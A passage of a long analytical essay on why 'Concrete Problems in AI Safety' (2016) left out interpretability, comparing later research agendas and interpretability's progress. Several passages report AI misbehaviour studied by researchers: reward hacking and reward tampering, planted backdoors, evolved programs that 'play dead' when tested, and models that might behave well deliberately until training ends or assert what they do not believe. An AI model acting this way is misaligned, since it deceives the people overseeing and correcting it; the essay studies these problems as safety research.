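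Amodei's 2025 essay suggests that this pessimism was normal. He writes that for decades the "conventional wisdom" was that models were inscrutable black boxes and that it was impossible to understand what they were thinking. He doesn't say who held this view in 2016 or whether he did. He was also introducing his account of how his company and others had overcome the problem, and he admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours it.

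Steinhardt's remark that transparency seemed hard to obtain is better evidence, because it shows that at least one of the six authors had this worry a year before the paper.

### Other hard problems made the list

Steinhardt recommended work on transparency despite his worry, so he evidently didn't think a problem has to be easy, or even fully solvable, to be worth pursuing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also includes reward hacking, although a full solution seemed very difficult to Amodei and colleagues. They single out tampering with the reward mechanism as particularly hard to avoid. Some of their remedies for side effects are also distant prospects. One is to have the agent understand the interests of everyone its actions affect, so that it avoids harming them. They suggest building on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", in which an agent and a person work together towards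 the person's goals, although they say that practical systems capable of this in general are still a long way off.

Someone who holds the tractability view could reply that partial progress is worth more on some problems than on others. A robot that breaks half as many vases is an improvement, but understanding half of a network gives no assurance of safety, because the dangerous part may be in the other half. This objection has some force if the aim is to certify a system as safe, though the paper's trip wires can't do that either. It is much less convincing if the aim is to find faults, because engineers can fix each fault they find even if they don't understand the rest of the network.

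The live viewer that Yosinski and colleagues built shows how partial understanding could already help with a problem on the list. It displays the activations in every layer of a network as someone moves about in front of a webcam. The network had learned 1,000 classes of object, which don't include people or most household things, so often there was no correct class for what the camera showed. The researchers expected steady, low-confidence predictions in such cases, but the probabilities jumped around in response to tiny changes, often just camera noise.

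Anyone could have seen that from the outputs, but the viewer also let researchers see where the problem was. The last three layers were oversensitive, while much of the computation in the earlier layers was stable, and detectors for things like faces and text kept working as people moved about. This gave researchers an idea of which layers to work on. The network was failing to detect that its inputs were unlike its training data, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats as a central difficulty of distributional shift. The paper cites this work for transparency but doesn't mention it in its section on distributional shift.

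Olah's career is another reason to doubt this view, because he probably would not have spent years on interpretability if he had thought it hopeless. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), a post about the work at Google Brain, describes how the dreamlike pictures of 2015 grew into a small art movement while the research behind them continued. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which was part of that research, begins by noting a growing sense that people need to be able to interpret neural networks. It treats activation maximisation and attribution as the two main threads of a new field.

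He might still have thought it hopeless for safety, at least in the near future, just as a biologist can spend a career studying cells without expecting to cure anything soon. Yosinski, Nguyen and their colleagues give similar reasons for their own work, saying that understanding networks is interesting in itself and helps people build better ones. They don't present either paper as being about accidents.

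"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concludes by calling for an approach to safety that stays relevant as autonomous systems become more powerful, which gave its authors a reason to discount methods that worked only on the networks of the day. Looking at pictures of neurons one at a time doesn't obviously meet that standard, because larger networks have more neurons. The most believable form of the tractability view seems to me to be that the authors saw that the tools could catch a network confusing arms with dumbbells, but didn't expect them to keep working as networks grew.

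### From circuits to December 2026

Later work in the field supports some of these doubts but not others. Olah and his colleagues soon went beyond single neurons and, in *Zoom In*, studied the connections between them. Amodei gives the example of a car-detecting neuron that responds to activity from wheel detectors in the lower part of the picture and combines it with other visual signals. This explains how the network computes something, which the pictures of 2015 couldn't do.

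The team had a very ambitious goal. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, said that an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original without changing its final accuracy. Filan noted that the circuits work involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and didn't expect that to scale.

Amodei, Olah and their colleagues at Anthropic found a new obstacle in language models, where most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. They called this superposition and explained it as a way for a model to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Superposition delayed progress until they and others turned to sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts, or "features", such as music genres that express discontent.

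Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers have also traced circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas activates, then combines with one for "capital" to activate one for Austin. In 2025 researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. He would still bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI.

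Some of the apparent progress may be illusory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

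By then, some leading teams were changing course. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

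The team was still working on safety after this change. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only their written output may miss more. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, which often depends on a model's internal reasoning when it acted. Explaining a model completely and being useful for safety have turned out to be separate goals, and a team can put less effort into one to pursue the other.

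Researchers disagree about how tangled networks are. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. That evidence came partly from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, now blames that network's architecture and weak tools. He found that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis. If he is right, networks looked so hard to understand partly because of a peculiarity of the ones people studied.

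None of this could have influenced a paper published in June 2016. The six researchers who wrote it had to judge from the pictures, the webcam viewer and their own hunches. Their judgement could have been sensible and still wrong, so the success or failure of later interpretability research doesn't show how hopeful they were in 2016. Remarks made close to the time are better evidence. Steinhardt's recommendation in 2015 and Amodei's answer to Wiblin in 2017 suggest that at least these two thought the subject worth pursuing.

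## The view that the paper was written to win agreement

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written mainly to persuade people, one of its authors has suggested. A subject worth pursuing can still be a poor choice for such a paper.

### The account in "Building Anthropic"

In December 2024, Anthropic released *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among its seven founders. One of them remembered "Concrete Problems" as the first mainstream paper on AI safety and asked where it had come from. Amodei said he had started it at Google to put off another project, and that he and Olah had decided to write down some open problems. People usually discussed AI safety in an "abstruse, abstract way", and the two wanted to ground it in the machine learning of the day.

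The next speaker called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people didn't take safety seriously at the time, he said, so the goal was to collect problems that researchers agreed were reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He said the list itself "hasn't held up that well" and was "not really the right problems", but he thought the paper had been a pretty important moment as a "consensus-building exercise".

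The speaker was almost certainly Olah. Only he and Amodei, of the people in the room, had worked on the paper, and Amodei had just given his own answer. An automatic transcript of the Anthropic conversation also assigns these remarks to the speaker who replies when someone addresses Chris, but its labels are unreliable. It assigns the same speaker the question about the paper's origins, which came from someone who was at OpenAI while Olah was still at Google.

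Olah's account deserves considerable weight because he was criticising his own paper. But he gave it eight years later, in a company's film about itself, and his answer described the purpose of the whole list without mentioning interpretability.

### Safety's reputation in 2016

Another founder, apparently the physicist Jared Kaplan, remembered talking to Amodei about "Concrete Problems" and sensing that AI researchers were "psychologically damaged by the AI winter". (AI winters were periods when the field failed to deliver what it had promised and lost funding.) Ambitious ideas seemed to him to be forbidden, and he said nobody could care about safety without first believing that AI might become really powerful. Amodei agreed, saying that in 2014 there were some things you just couldn't say. He thinks this mentality lasted until about 2022.

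A speaker who was probably Olah then distinguished two kinds of caution. One is taking the possible harms of a technology seriously, and the other is considering it arrogant to believe that an idea might succeed at all. His example of the second was Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 resisted the idea of an atomic bomb while other physicists took it seriously because they were worried about it. The speaker thought the second kind had also dominated AI.

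Remarks from the time fit these memories. In August 2016, Conn recalled that Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A year later, Amodei told Wiblin that machine learning researchers had largely thought AI safety was about fears that AIs would "malevolently rise up and ...". Those who knew better, he said, still worried that talking about safety would feed such fears. He called this "a silly state of affairs". He said that even at OpenAI, where most people thought the issues were worth considering, many doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet.

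Amodei and colleagues wrote with these readers in mind. They cite two critics, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, when they complain that talk of superintelligence can become too speculative. They also appeal to their readers' interests, warning in the conclusion that even small accidents could cause "a justified loss of trust in automated systems". In the acknowledgements they thank 29 people by name, including Jeff Dean and Peter Norvig at Google, the philosopher Toby Ord and MIRI's Jessica Taylor, as well as the Google Brain team for encouraging publication.

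Olah took a similar tone when he announced the paper on Google's research blog. He called for "rigorous, open, cross-institution work" and reassured readers that machine learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the five problems.

### Amodei's middle ground

Amodei was also dissatisfied with the people who did worry about AI. He told Wiblin that the safety community discussed future AI very abstractly, for example by asking what an agent with a certain utility function would have an incentive to do. He thought these discussions rested on many unstated assumptions and gave researchers nothing to act on.

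In the Conn interview, Amodei placed the paper between two bodies of work. The first was existing machine learning research, much of it rather old and tied to particular applications. The second was the writing of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who came from outside machine learning and warned about AI smarter than people. Amodei found their writing thought-provoking, but as a researcher he wanted to stick for now to the kinds of system that people were already building. He saw a "middle space" for principled but much more concrete work on current systems and those of the next few years.

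To occupy that space, a problem had to exist in both a small and a large version. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of distributional shift. The small version was Google's photo software mislabelling people. In the large version, developers train a very capable AI in a simulation and then put it into the real world, where it accidentally breaks a lot of things. Researchers could already work on the small version and update their methods as systems became more powerful.

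By Amodei's own report, the approach worked. He told Seth Baum, who interviewed him for the Conn podcast, that the response had been more positive than he expected. The press treated the authors as serious engineers rather than alarmists, with headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly dismissed the long-term worries, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that what had put off people like Etzioni was vagueness about how anyone could work on the problem. (Etzioni was a well-chosen reader to win over. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had called on the field to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people, and "Concrete Problems" cites their paper among earlier calls for safety research.)

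According to Amodei, people who worried about superintelligence also liked the paper, because they could see their own concerns as extreme cases of the five problems. He was describing the reception of his own paper two months after it came out, so he may have heard mostly from people who approved.

### How such an aim could shape a list

Authors who want agreement have a reason to prefer problems on which scattered groups have already done respectable work. They can then present safety as something many researchers are working on without using the word. The section on distributional shift does this very thoroughly. It borrows from statistics and especially from econometrics, where economists had long studied how to draw reliable conclusions from a model that is only partly right. Amodei and colleagues give the example

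y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, with E[v | x] = 0

in which the output y is a weighted sum of the inputs x plus some noise v. The noise has to average zero for any given input, but nothing else about it needs to be known. That is enough to work out the weights w\*, and those weights still give the smallest squared error when the mix of inputs changes. Economists had built a large set of tools on this idea, and the authors suggest that machine learning could use them.

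A sceptic could hardly object to that as science fiction. The same goes for safe exploration, which already had its own surveys and test problems.

Wanting agreement could also have led the authors to avoid subjects that other researchers regarded as their own. Amodei told Baum that his colleagues differed over which social effects of AI they cared about most, with some more interested in fairness or economics, but that he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on them. A paper about accidents did not need to compete with fairness research, or with the work on transparency that often went with it. The authors could show support for both by listing them as related problems, without taking them over.

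This fits transparency less well than it fits privacy or security. In section 8, Amodei and colleagues describe all six of their related problems as "emerging themes", which doesn't sound like a description of long-established neighbouring fields. The works they cite on transparency were all recent. If interpretability research on neural networks had its own community, Olah was a prominent member and could have spoken for it.

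Researchers also disagreed about what interpretability meant, as Lipton complained that same June. Anyone trying to get 20 colleagues to support a list might well avoid a problem that each of them would define differently. This seems the most plausible way that seeking agreement could have counted against interpretability in particular, although none of the authors has mentioned it.

### A respectable subject

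Fear of ridicule can't have kept interpretability off the list. Google had published "Inceptionism" on its research blog in June 2015, and Olah announced "Concrete Problems" on the same blog a year later.

Safety was the subject that needed protecting. If the authors wanted familiar, harmless-sounding research to put beside the stranger parts of their list, interpretability would have served well, for example with pictures of what an image network had learned about dumbbells. It also had the small and large versions that Amodei wanted problems to have. An engineer could start by looking for a mistake in a photo classifier, and later use better tools to look for a dangerous aim in a much more capable system.

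"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses research by some of Olah's co-authors. Its section on distributional shift describes a method by Steinhardt and Percy Liang for estimating how often a model is wrong when nobody has labelled the right answers. It also reports Amodei's finding that speech recognisers trained on several kinds of data cope better with new kinds. Olah may have felt awkward about promoting his own speciality in a paper meant to represent a consensus, but the paper could have included his research as well.

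Near the end of the film *Building Anthropic*, Amodei named interpretability as an area where the views of "everyone wise" were about to turn out wrong. In *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a LessWrong post of excerpts from the film with commentary, the writer identifies Amodei as the speaker, says they would bet against him and wishes that Anthropic relied less on interpretability. If people still disagreed about the subject's prospects in 2024, a strong claim for it in 2016 might have lost the paper some support. But the authors asked for work on reward hacking without promising that it would succeed, and they could have done the same for interpretability.

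### Problems from the other camp

Olah's account fits safe exploration and distributional shift much better than it fits side effects and reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues say there was less prior work on the last two, and suggest this is because they mostly appear in complex environments and sophisticated agents. An author who wanted only problems that machine learning researchers already accepted would have left both out.

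Much of the earlier thinking on side effects and reward hacking came from people who studied very advanced AI. For side effects, "Concrete Problems" cites *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, an informal 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Concrete Problems" describes reward hacking as a more general form of "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and credits MIRI with having studied wireheading, "albeit at a more philosophical level".

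Olah's account may still hold, because the paper had two audiences. Machine learning researchers could recognise safe exploration and distributional shift as their own subjects, and people worried about superintelligence could do the same with side effects and reward hacking. Amodei named side effects and reward hacking when he explained to Baum why the second group had liked the paper. Scalable oversight owed a lot to Christiano, who wrote about advanced AI but tied it to current methods. The list seems to combine problems that appealed to each group.

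But if the authors were building a coalition, interpretability was an even stronger candidate for the list. MIRI had argued in 2013 that transparent methods would make future AI safer, and a machine learning team at Google was publishing pictures of the insides of networks. Few other subjects had support from both AI safety and machine learning researchers.

Amodei's earlier accounts also make the process sound less political. In 2016 he recalled starting from failures he already had in mind, and in 2017 he told Wiblin that the six authors had all thought a little about the problem and "decided to get together and write down all of our ideas". In this version the problems came first, so concern about what colleagues would accept could only have changed or shortened an existing list. The two accounts are compatible, since Amodei may have supplied most of the categories while Olah gathered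 support around the office. Olah says he was asking his 20 colleagues to support publication, which is different from asking them to choose the problems. Nothing either man has said suggests that interpretability was on an early list and that somebody objected to it.

### "Not really the right problems"

Olah's later verdict could be read as an admission that interpretability should have been on the list. He has since spent years on the subject, and Amodei has come to treat it as part of the same effort. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Amodei named interpretability and "Concrete Problems" together as examples of the founders' safety research. At the end of the 2024 film, another founder returned to "Concrete Problems" and said that much of the safety work since then had been important, but that researchers were only now glimpsing the risks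 that very advanced systems might pose, and could study them directly "with interpretability, with other kinds of safety mechanisms".

Olah didn't say which problems were wrong or what should have replaced them. Later in the conversation he talked at some length about why interpretability excites him. One reason was "obviously safety", and the other, which he found just as meaningful, was that neural networks are full of beautiful structure that people don't bother to look at. He could easily have added that the 2016 paper had missed this, but he didn't. His verdict also seems a little harsh on reward hacking, which researchers were still testing for in language models in 2026.

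The political account explains a lot about the paper's character, including its modest tone, its spread of institutions and its preference for familiar problems. It gives no specific reason for leaving interpretability out, but it means the omission needs less explanation. A list meant to convince sceptical colleagues that AI safety contained some real problems didn't have to be complete. Amodei told Wiblin that he wouldn't say the five problems covered everything that could go wrong with powerful systems. He wanted researchers to start on the ones they could already identify, and expected to leave some of the others until very late.

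## Testing the explanations against other research agendas

Since June 2016, other people have drawn up lists of AI safety research, some with help from the six authors. Each of the five explanations implies something about those lists. For example, if difficulty was enough to keep interpretability out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", other people who think it is hard should have left it out of their lists too.

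### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation of the omission | What other lists should look like if it is right |
|---|---|
| The list names failures and interpretability is a tool | Lists of failures omit interpretability, and lists sorted by research activity include it |
| The authors were focused on reinforcement learning | Lists mainly about agents trained by reward omit it, and lists about other models include it |
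| It offered no ready experiments or measures | Lists that require a benchmark or a ready experiment omit it |
| It looked too hard to be useful for safety | Lists that rate it as hard omit it |
| The paper was written to win agreement | Lists meant to win over a broad audience omit it, and lists for people already worried about AI include it |

DeepMind's gridworlds, which left interpretability out because it was hard to turn into a scored test, already fit the third prediction.

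This is a rough test, because several explanations can be true at once and a single list can fit several predictions. The lists also aren't independent, since Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, led two of them and contributed to a third.

Most of the lists also date from 2021 or later. By then researchers had traced small algorithms inside image networks, and they were worried about large language models. Interpretability was an easier choice than it had been in 2016, so its presence on a later list is weak evidence of what the six authors thought. Its position on the list and the other items there are more informative.

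### A government plan from the same year

One agenda that does date from 2016 is the US government's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published that October. It came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on information technology, and was meant to direct public money to AI research that industry was unlikely to fund. Its seven strategies cover long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared data, standards and benchmarks, and the supply of AI experts.

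In its safety strategy, NITRD called the lack of methods for making AI systems safe and predictable a critical gap. The first need it named in response was for "explainable and transparent systems" that users trust and that are sure to act as the user intended. The ethics strategy also calls for decisions that are easy to interpret, so that people can check them for bias.

NITRD described a possible "third wave" of AI, only just beginning, in which systems would explain the basis for their outputs and let people correct them. It didn't think researchers already knew how to build such systems.

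"Concrete Problems" and the NITRD plan appeared only four months apart, so they drew on almost the same knowledge. The plan shows that people looking at AI safety in 2016 could put explainability first. It also weakens the view that including interpretability would have reduced support for "Concrete Problems", because a government plan needs broad support as well, and NITRD evidently didn't regard explainability as a liability.

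The plan is less useful for choosing among the other explanations, because it fits most of them. Its strategies are kinds of research to fund rather than kinds of accident, so the tool explanation would lead us to expect explainability among them. The plan also covers all of AI rather than agents in particular. And it could include harder problems that weren't ready for experiments, because NITRD was willing to wait ten years or more for some of the research to produce results. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant to get readers working straight away.

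NITRD's term "explainable" also covered more than the work that "Concrete Problems" cites under transparency. NITRD wanted systems that their users could trust. A system might meet that goal by giving users sound reasons for its decisions, even if nobody knew what its neurons did.

### The list five years later

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is the closest successor to the 2016 paper. Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the 2016 paper's six authors, also co-wrote it. It presents "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", informed by five years of hindsight. Like the 2016 paper, it was meant to cover problems that were ready for research.

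"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" sorts its problems by what researchers can do about a hazard. *Robustness* research helps systems withstand hazards, *monitoring* identifies them, *alignment* gives systems better objectives and makes them pursue those objectives safely, and *systemic safety* deals with dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. The four areas contain twelve narrower problems in total.

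If the tool explanation is right, a list sorted this way should include interpretability. It does, but not under its own name. One of the monitoring problems is "hidden model functionality", meaning things a model can do that its developers don't know about. Some of these are backdoors planted by an attacker. For example, a facial recognition system that controls the door to a building might work normally except that it always lets in anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Others are unintended. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it bigger, although nobody had explicitly trained it to.

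Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tools for inspecting models to find such abilities. One would predict what a model can do from its weights alone, which might reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. They also suggest planting hidden functions in models to check that a detection method finds known flaws. Olah's auditing game had used the same idea two years earlier, and "Concrete Problems" lacked this kind of experiment for interpretability.

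So the list gained a new failure, and inspection appeared under it as a way to deal with it. The 2016 MIRI agenda had done much the same with the oversight of deceptive systems. This is good evidence for the version of the tool explanation in which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed no failure that obviously called for interpretability. Hendrycks and colleagues say that emergent capabilities are a new problem, which arose from recent progress with very large models. The six authors had no such models to study in 2016.

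They did have the idea of a system that hides what it can do, however, and the 2021 paper's main example is some simple digital organisms, not a neural network. The organisms, which evolve inside a computer, learned to detect when a researcher was testing them, and would "play dead" during the test and behave differently afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention Volkswagen, which built cars that could get past emissions tests.

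"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" mentions opacity itself only in its introduction, as a reason why older safety methods won't be enough. Engineers can't check a machine learning system as they would check ordinary software, because its behaviour depends on "inscrutable weights". The paper also repeats Steinhardt's 2015 complaints about fragile, monolithic models. Steinhardt co-wrote both this 2021 paper and the 2016 one, and neither lists opacity as a separate problem, which suggests that he was content to treat it as a background condition.

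The revision also changed which problems counted as part of safety. Of the six related problems in "Concrete Problems", Hendrycks and colleagues still keep policy, privacy and fairness separate from their main list. They move security and abuse into it, as work on attacks and on malicious use, along with part of transparency. Scalable oversight and safe exploration no longer have their own headings. Because the headings changed so much in five years, a subject's lack of one in any given year is weak evidence of what people thought of it.

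The appendix rates each of the twelve problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hidden model functionality scores two for tractability, which means that Hendrycks and colleagues expected steady progress. Value clarification (using AI to improve people's ethical views) and unintended consequences (the successor to negative side effects) get the lowest score, which means that they didn't expect even a large research effort to achieve much yet. They still listed both problems, so they didn't exclude a problem for difficulty alone.

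### What the critics found missing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) criticizes the 2016 list by comparing three of its five problems with real-world failures. It does not include the omission of transparency among the list's faults.

For safe exploration, they looked at two fatal crashes involving cars with automated driving. In March 2018 an Uber test car failed to identify a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona, and killed her. US accident investigators attributed the crash mainly to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, although they could have. In the other crash, in 2016, a Tesla failed to distinguish the side of a white lorry from the sky. The investigators' findings included the driver's overreliance on the automation.

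For scalable oversight, they describe an IBM system for advising on cancer treatment. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. The system learned from medical guidelines and journals because privacy law prevented it from using patients' records. A new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on a trial with only four lung cancer patients, but the system didn't change its advice.

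Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 list neglects everyday engineering mistakes, that researchers should check their safety problems against real cases, and that people other than the designers should also have a say in what counts as safe. The Tesla case comes closest to interpretability, because the driver didn't understand the system's limits. But a driver needs to know when the car can't handle a situation, and a clear warning could convey that without explaining the system's neurons.

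This gives slight support to the idea that opacity isn't an accident in itself. Investigators identified inattentive operators and careless managers as causes. The support is slight because Raji and Dobbe were mainly interested in organisations and power, and would probably have regarded interpretability as one more technical fix. They also didn't examine reward hacking or distributional shift, the two problems for which inspecting a network seems most useful.

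### Failures and research problems in one paper

The clearest test of the tool explanation comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which lists failures and research problems separately. The paper is a guide for researchers who want to work out how their projects affect existential risk, the risk of a disaster that permanently limits humanity's potential.

Their first list has eight "hazards and failure modes": AI weapons, human dependence on machines, mass disinformation, badly specified objectives, the permanent entrenchment of one group's values, unexpected capabilities, deception, and power-seeking. Opacity is not on it. Their second list has twelve research problems, sorted into the same four areas as in 2021, and includes transparency under monitoring. The tool explanation predicts this pattern. A difference of opinion about interpretability can't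 account for it, because the same two people wrote both lists.

Hendrycks and Mazeika expect transparency tools to help uncover deception, reveal unexpected capabilities and show how a system might fail. If the research succeeded, a person could predict how a model would behave in various situations without testing it, which is close to the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. When Hendrycks and Mazeika later match research to each of the eight failures, they mention transparency under unexpected capabilities but not under deception, which is probably an oversight.

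They also explain why a list of failures isn't enough. Engineers who study the safety of complex systems, they say, no longer expect every accident to have a single root cause. Many things contribute indirectly, such as a company's attitude to safety or the quality of its monitoring tools. They therefore call it "simplistic" to ask every project to show that it reduces risk directly. They count transparency as a general principle of safe design, along with others such as having backups for critical parts. A factor that makes every kind of accident a little more likely doesn't fit naturally under any of the headings of "Concrete Problems".

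Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest dividing much of safety research into three areas: security, transparency and machine ethics. Transparency is absent from the paper's list of eight failures but is one of its twelve research problems and one of its three broad areas, so its position depends heavily on what each list is for.

The paper also contains the clearest counterexample to the prediction about difficulty. Hendrycks and Mazeika include transparency even though they give it the lowest rating for tractability. They give it the top rating for importance, but the lowest for neglectedness because so many people already work on it. None of the other eleven problems has the lowest rating for both tractability and neglectedness.

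Those ratings might still have mattered on a shorter list. Adding them up is crude, but it leaves transparency tied for last with one other problem. If Hendrycks and Mazeika had had room for only five problems, they could easily have left transparency out. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did list only five, so this evidence weakens but does not refute the view that interpretability looked too hard.

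The neglectedness rating suggests a sixth possible explanation, that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out interpretability because other people were already working on it. But that can't have been the deciding reason in 2016, because the paper included safe exploration, on which others had already done a lot of work.

Difficulty and the lack of measures may also be related. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that a problem is more likely to be tractable if researchers have turned it into benchmarks and are making progress on them. They rate detecting "trojans", their word for backdoors, as more tractable than transparency. Both involve finding out what a model might do before it does it, but it is easy to score whether a method detects a planted trojan, as it was with the planted fault in the husky study.

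### Olah's case for funding

In 2021 Olah himself argued for interpretability as safety research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, was inviting proposals for work on AI alignment and offering up to $1 million per project. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the request, were concerned with advanced systems built from large neural networks. Training such a system on rewards from human evaluators might give it good objectives, but they thought this could go wrong if the evaluators' feedback was inadequate, or if the system competently pursued the wrong objective in situations unlike its training.

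They asked for work in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Steinhardt wrote *Measuring and forecasting risks* with input from the researcher Beth Barnes. He argued that measuring the risks systematically would spur progress on them, and noted that AI systems were becoming harder to understand and control.

Olah wrote the interpretability topic, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted for him as *Interpretability*. In it, he divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers could anticipate a known problem or easily see it in a model's behaviour, so they could test for it and probably correct it with human feedback. It was much less clear what they could do about problems nobody had thought to test for.

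Olah argued that software engineers face the same difficulty and deal with it by reading the code. He compared a network's parameters to a program in assembly language, the low-level instructions a processor follows. If researchers could translate the parameters into algorithms that people understand, auditors could look for unexpected faults as they do in ordinary software. He cited CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers had found neurons in it related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other sensitive subjects, whereas most work on bias considered only a few categories, such as race and gender.

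This distinction may explain the omission better than the one between failures and tools. A list of concrete problems can include only problems that someone has foreseen, so interpretability does not naturally belong on it if it is most valuable for unforeseen ones. But Olah added that developers may foresee a problem and still not know whether training has removed it. A model might behave well in training and fail in a new setting, or even behave well on purpose until training is over. Failure in a new setting is a problem of distributional shift, which was on the 2016 list, so his later argument also gives a reason to have mentioned interpretability there.

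Two of the other explanations fit these agendas poorly. If the RL explanation were right, Beckstead and Bergal should have passed over interpretability, since they were worried about systems trained by reward, but they did not. Olah's examples came from image networks and language models, and nobody seems to have thought this made interpretability irrelevant.

According to Bergal and Beckstead's post, nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, working out about 30% of its neurons. The largest circuit they had reverse-engineered, which detects curves, had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model. Olah called this the main weakness of his approach. He hoped that regularities in networks would make the work more manageable, as they already had in the early layers of image networks, where one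 kind of symmetry could simplify a circuit by up to a factor of 50.

Christiano, another of the six authors, commented under the post that he was "very excited" about this research, especially work on small parts of models done without worrying too much about whether it would scale. He thought it could provide convincing warnings of future risks, and said it was a big part of many existing accounts of how people might build aligned AI. By 2021, at least, doubts about whether the research would scale to larger networks didn't put him off.

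The request offers more support for the view that interpretability lacked measures. Steinhardt's research direction included reward hacking and unexpected capabilities as things to measure, while Olah's topic had no benchmark. Olah instead proposed other signs of success, such as explaining why every parameter has the value it has, or rebuilding a network by hand from a theory of how it works, without looking at the original. Researchers had roughly passed these demanding tests for the curve circuits, but passing them shows that someone has understood a network without showing that it is any safer.

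The request also fits the view that "Concrete Problems" was written to win agreement. Beckstead and Bergal were addressing researchers who understood their worries about advanced AI, or were willing to learn about them, so they had less need for a list that would reassure sceptics. They could also fund the work they requested. Open Philanthropy recommended grants totalling $14,459,002 in April 2022, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The recipients included David Bau, who had led the work on scoring neurons against human concepts.

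### A consensus in 2026

If seeking agreement tends to keep interpretability off a list, the effect should be strongest in a document written to record agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for which Casper and Mindermann (2026) were lead writers, sets out the technical research that its contributors broadly agree should come first. It grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society.

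The document's four parts cover assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. The part on development follows the stages of traditional safety engineering, in which developers specify what a system should do, build it, and then verify that it meets the specification. Reward hacking and unintended consequences come under specification, while interpretability comes under verification, along with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and mathematical guarantees.

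This arrangement supports the tool explanation. Two of the five problems from 2016 appear at the stage where developers can make a mistake, and interpretability appears at the stage where they check for it. "Concrete Problems" sorted its problems by the mistake behind each one, so it had no separate category for checking.

Casper and Mindermann acknowledge the disagreement about interpretability's value. They say that it offers unique ways to identify deception and other harmful behaviour, and that developers have used it to supplement their tests of some leading models. But they also say it is unclear "if and how much unique, practical value" the mechanistic techniques provide. A group that wanted agreement could evidently include a disputed subject by stating the dispute, and the six authors could have done the same. The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2026 the contributors no longer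 had to establish AI safety as a respectable subject, and they had far more room than a list of five problems allows.

In one case, dishonesty, interpretability does more than check for a failure. Casper and Mindermann define dishonesty as a system asserting something contrary to what it internally "believes". Its outputs alone can't show whether it has done this, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. They note that mechanistic techniques can sometimes suggest what the system takes to be true. Developers who want to prevent dishonesty therefore need some way of looking inside the system to recognise it, which wasn't true of any of the five problems in 2016.

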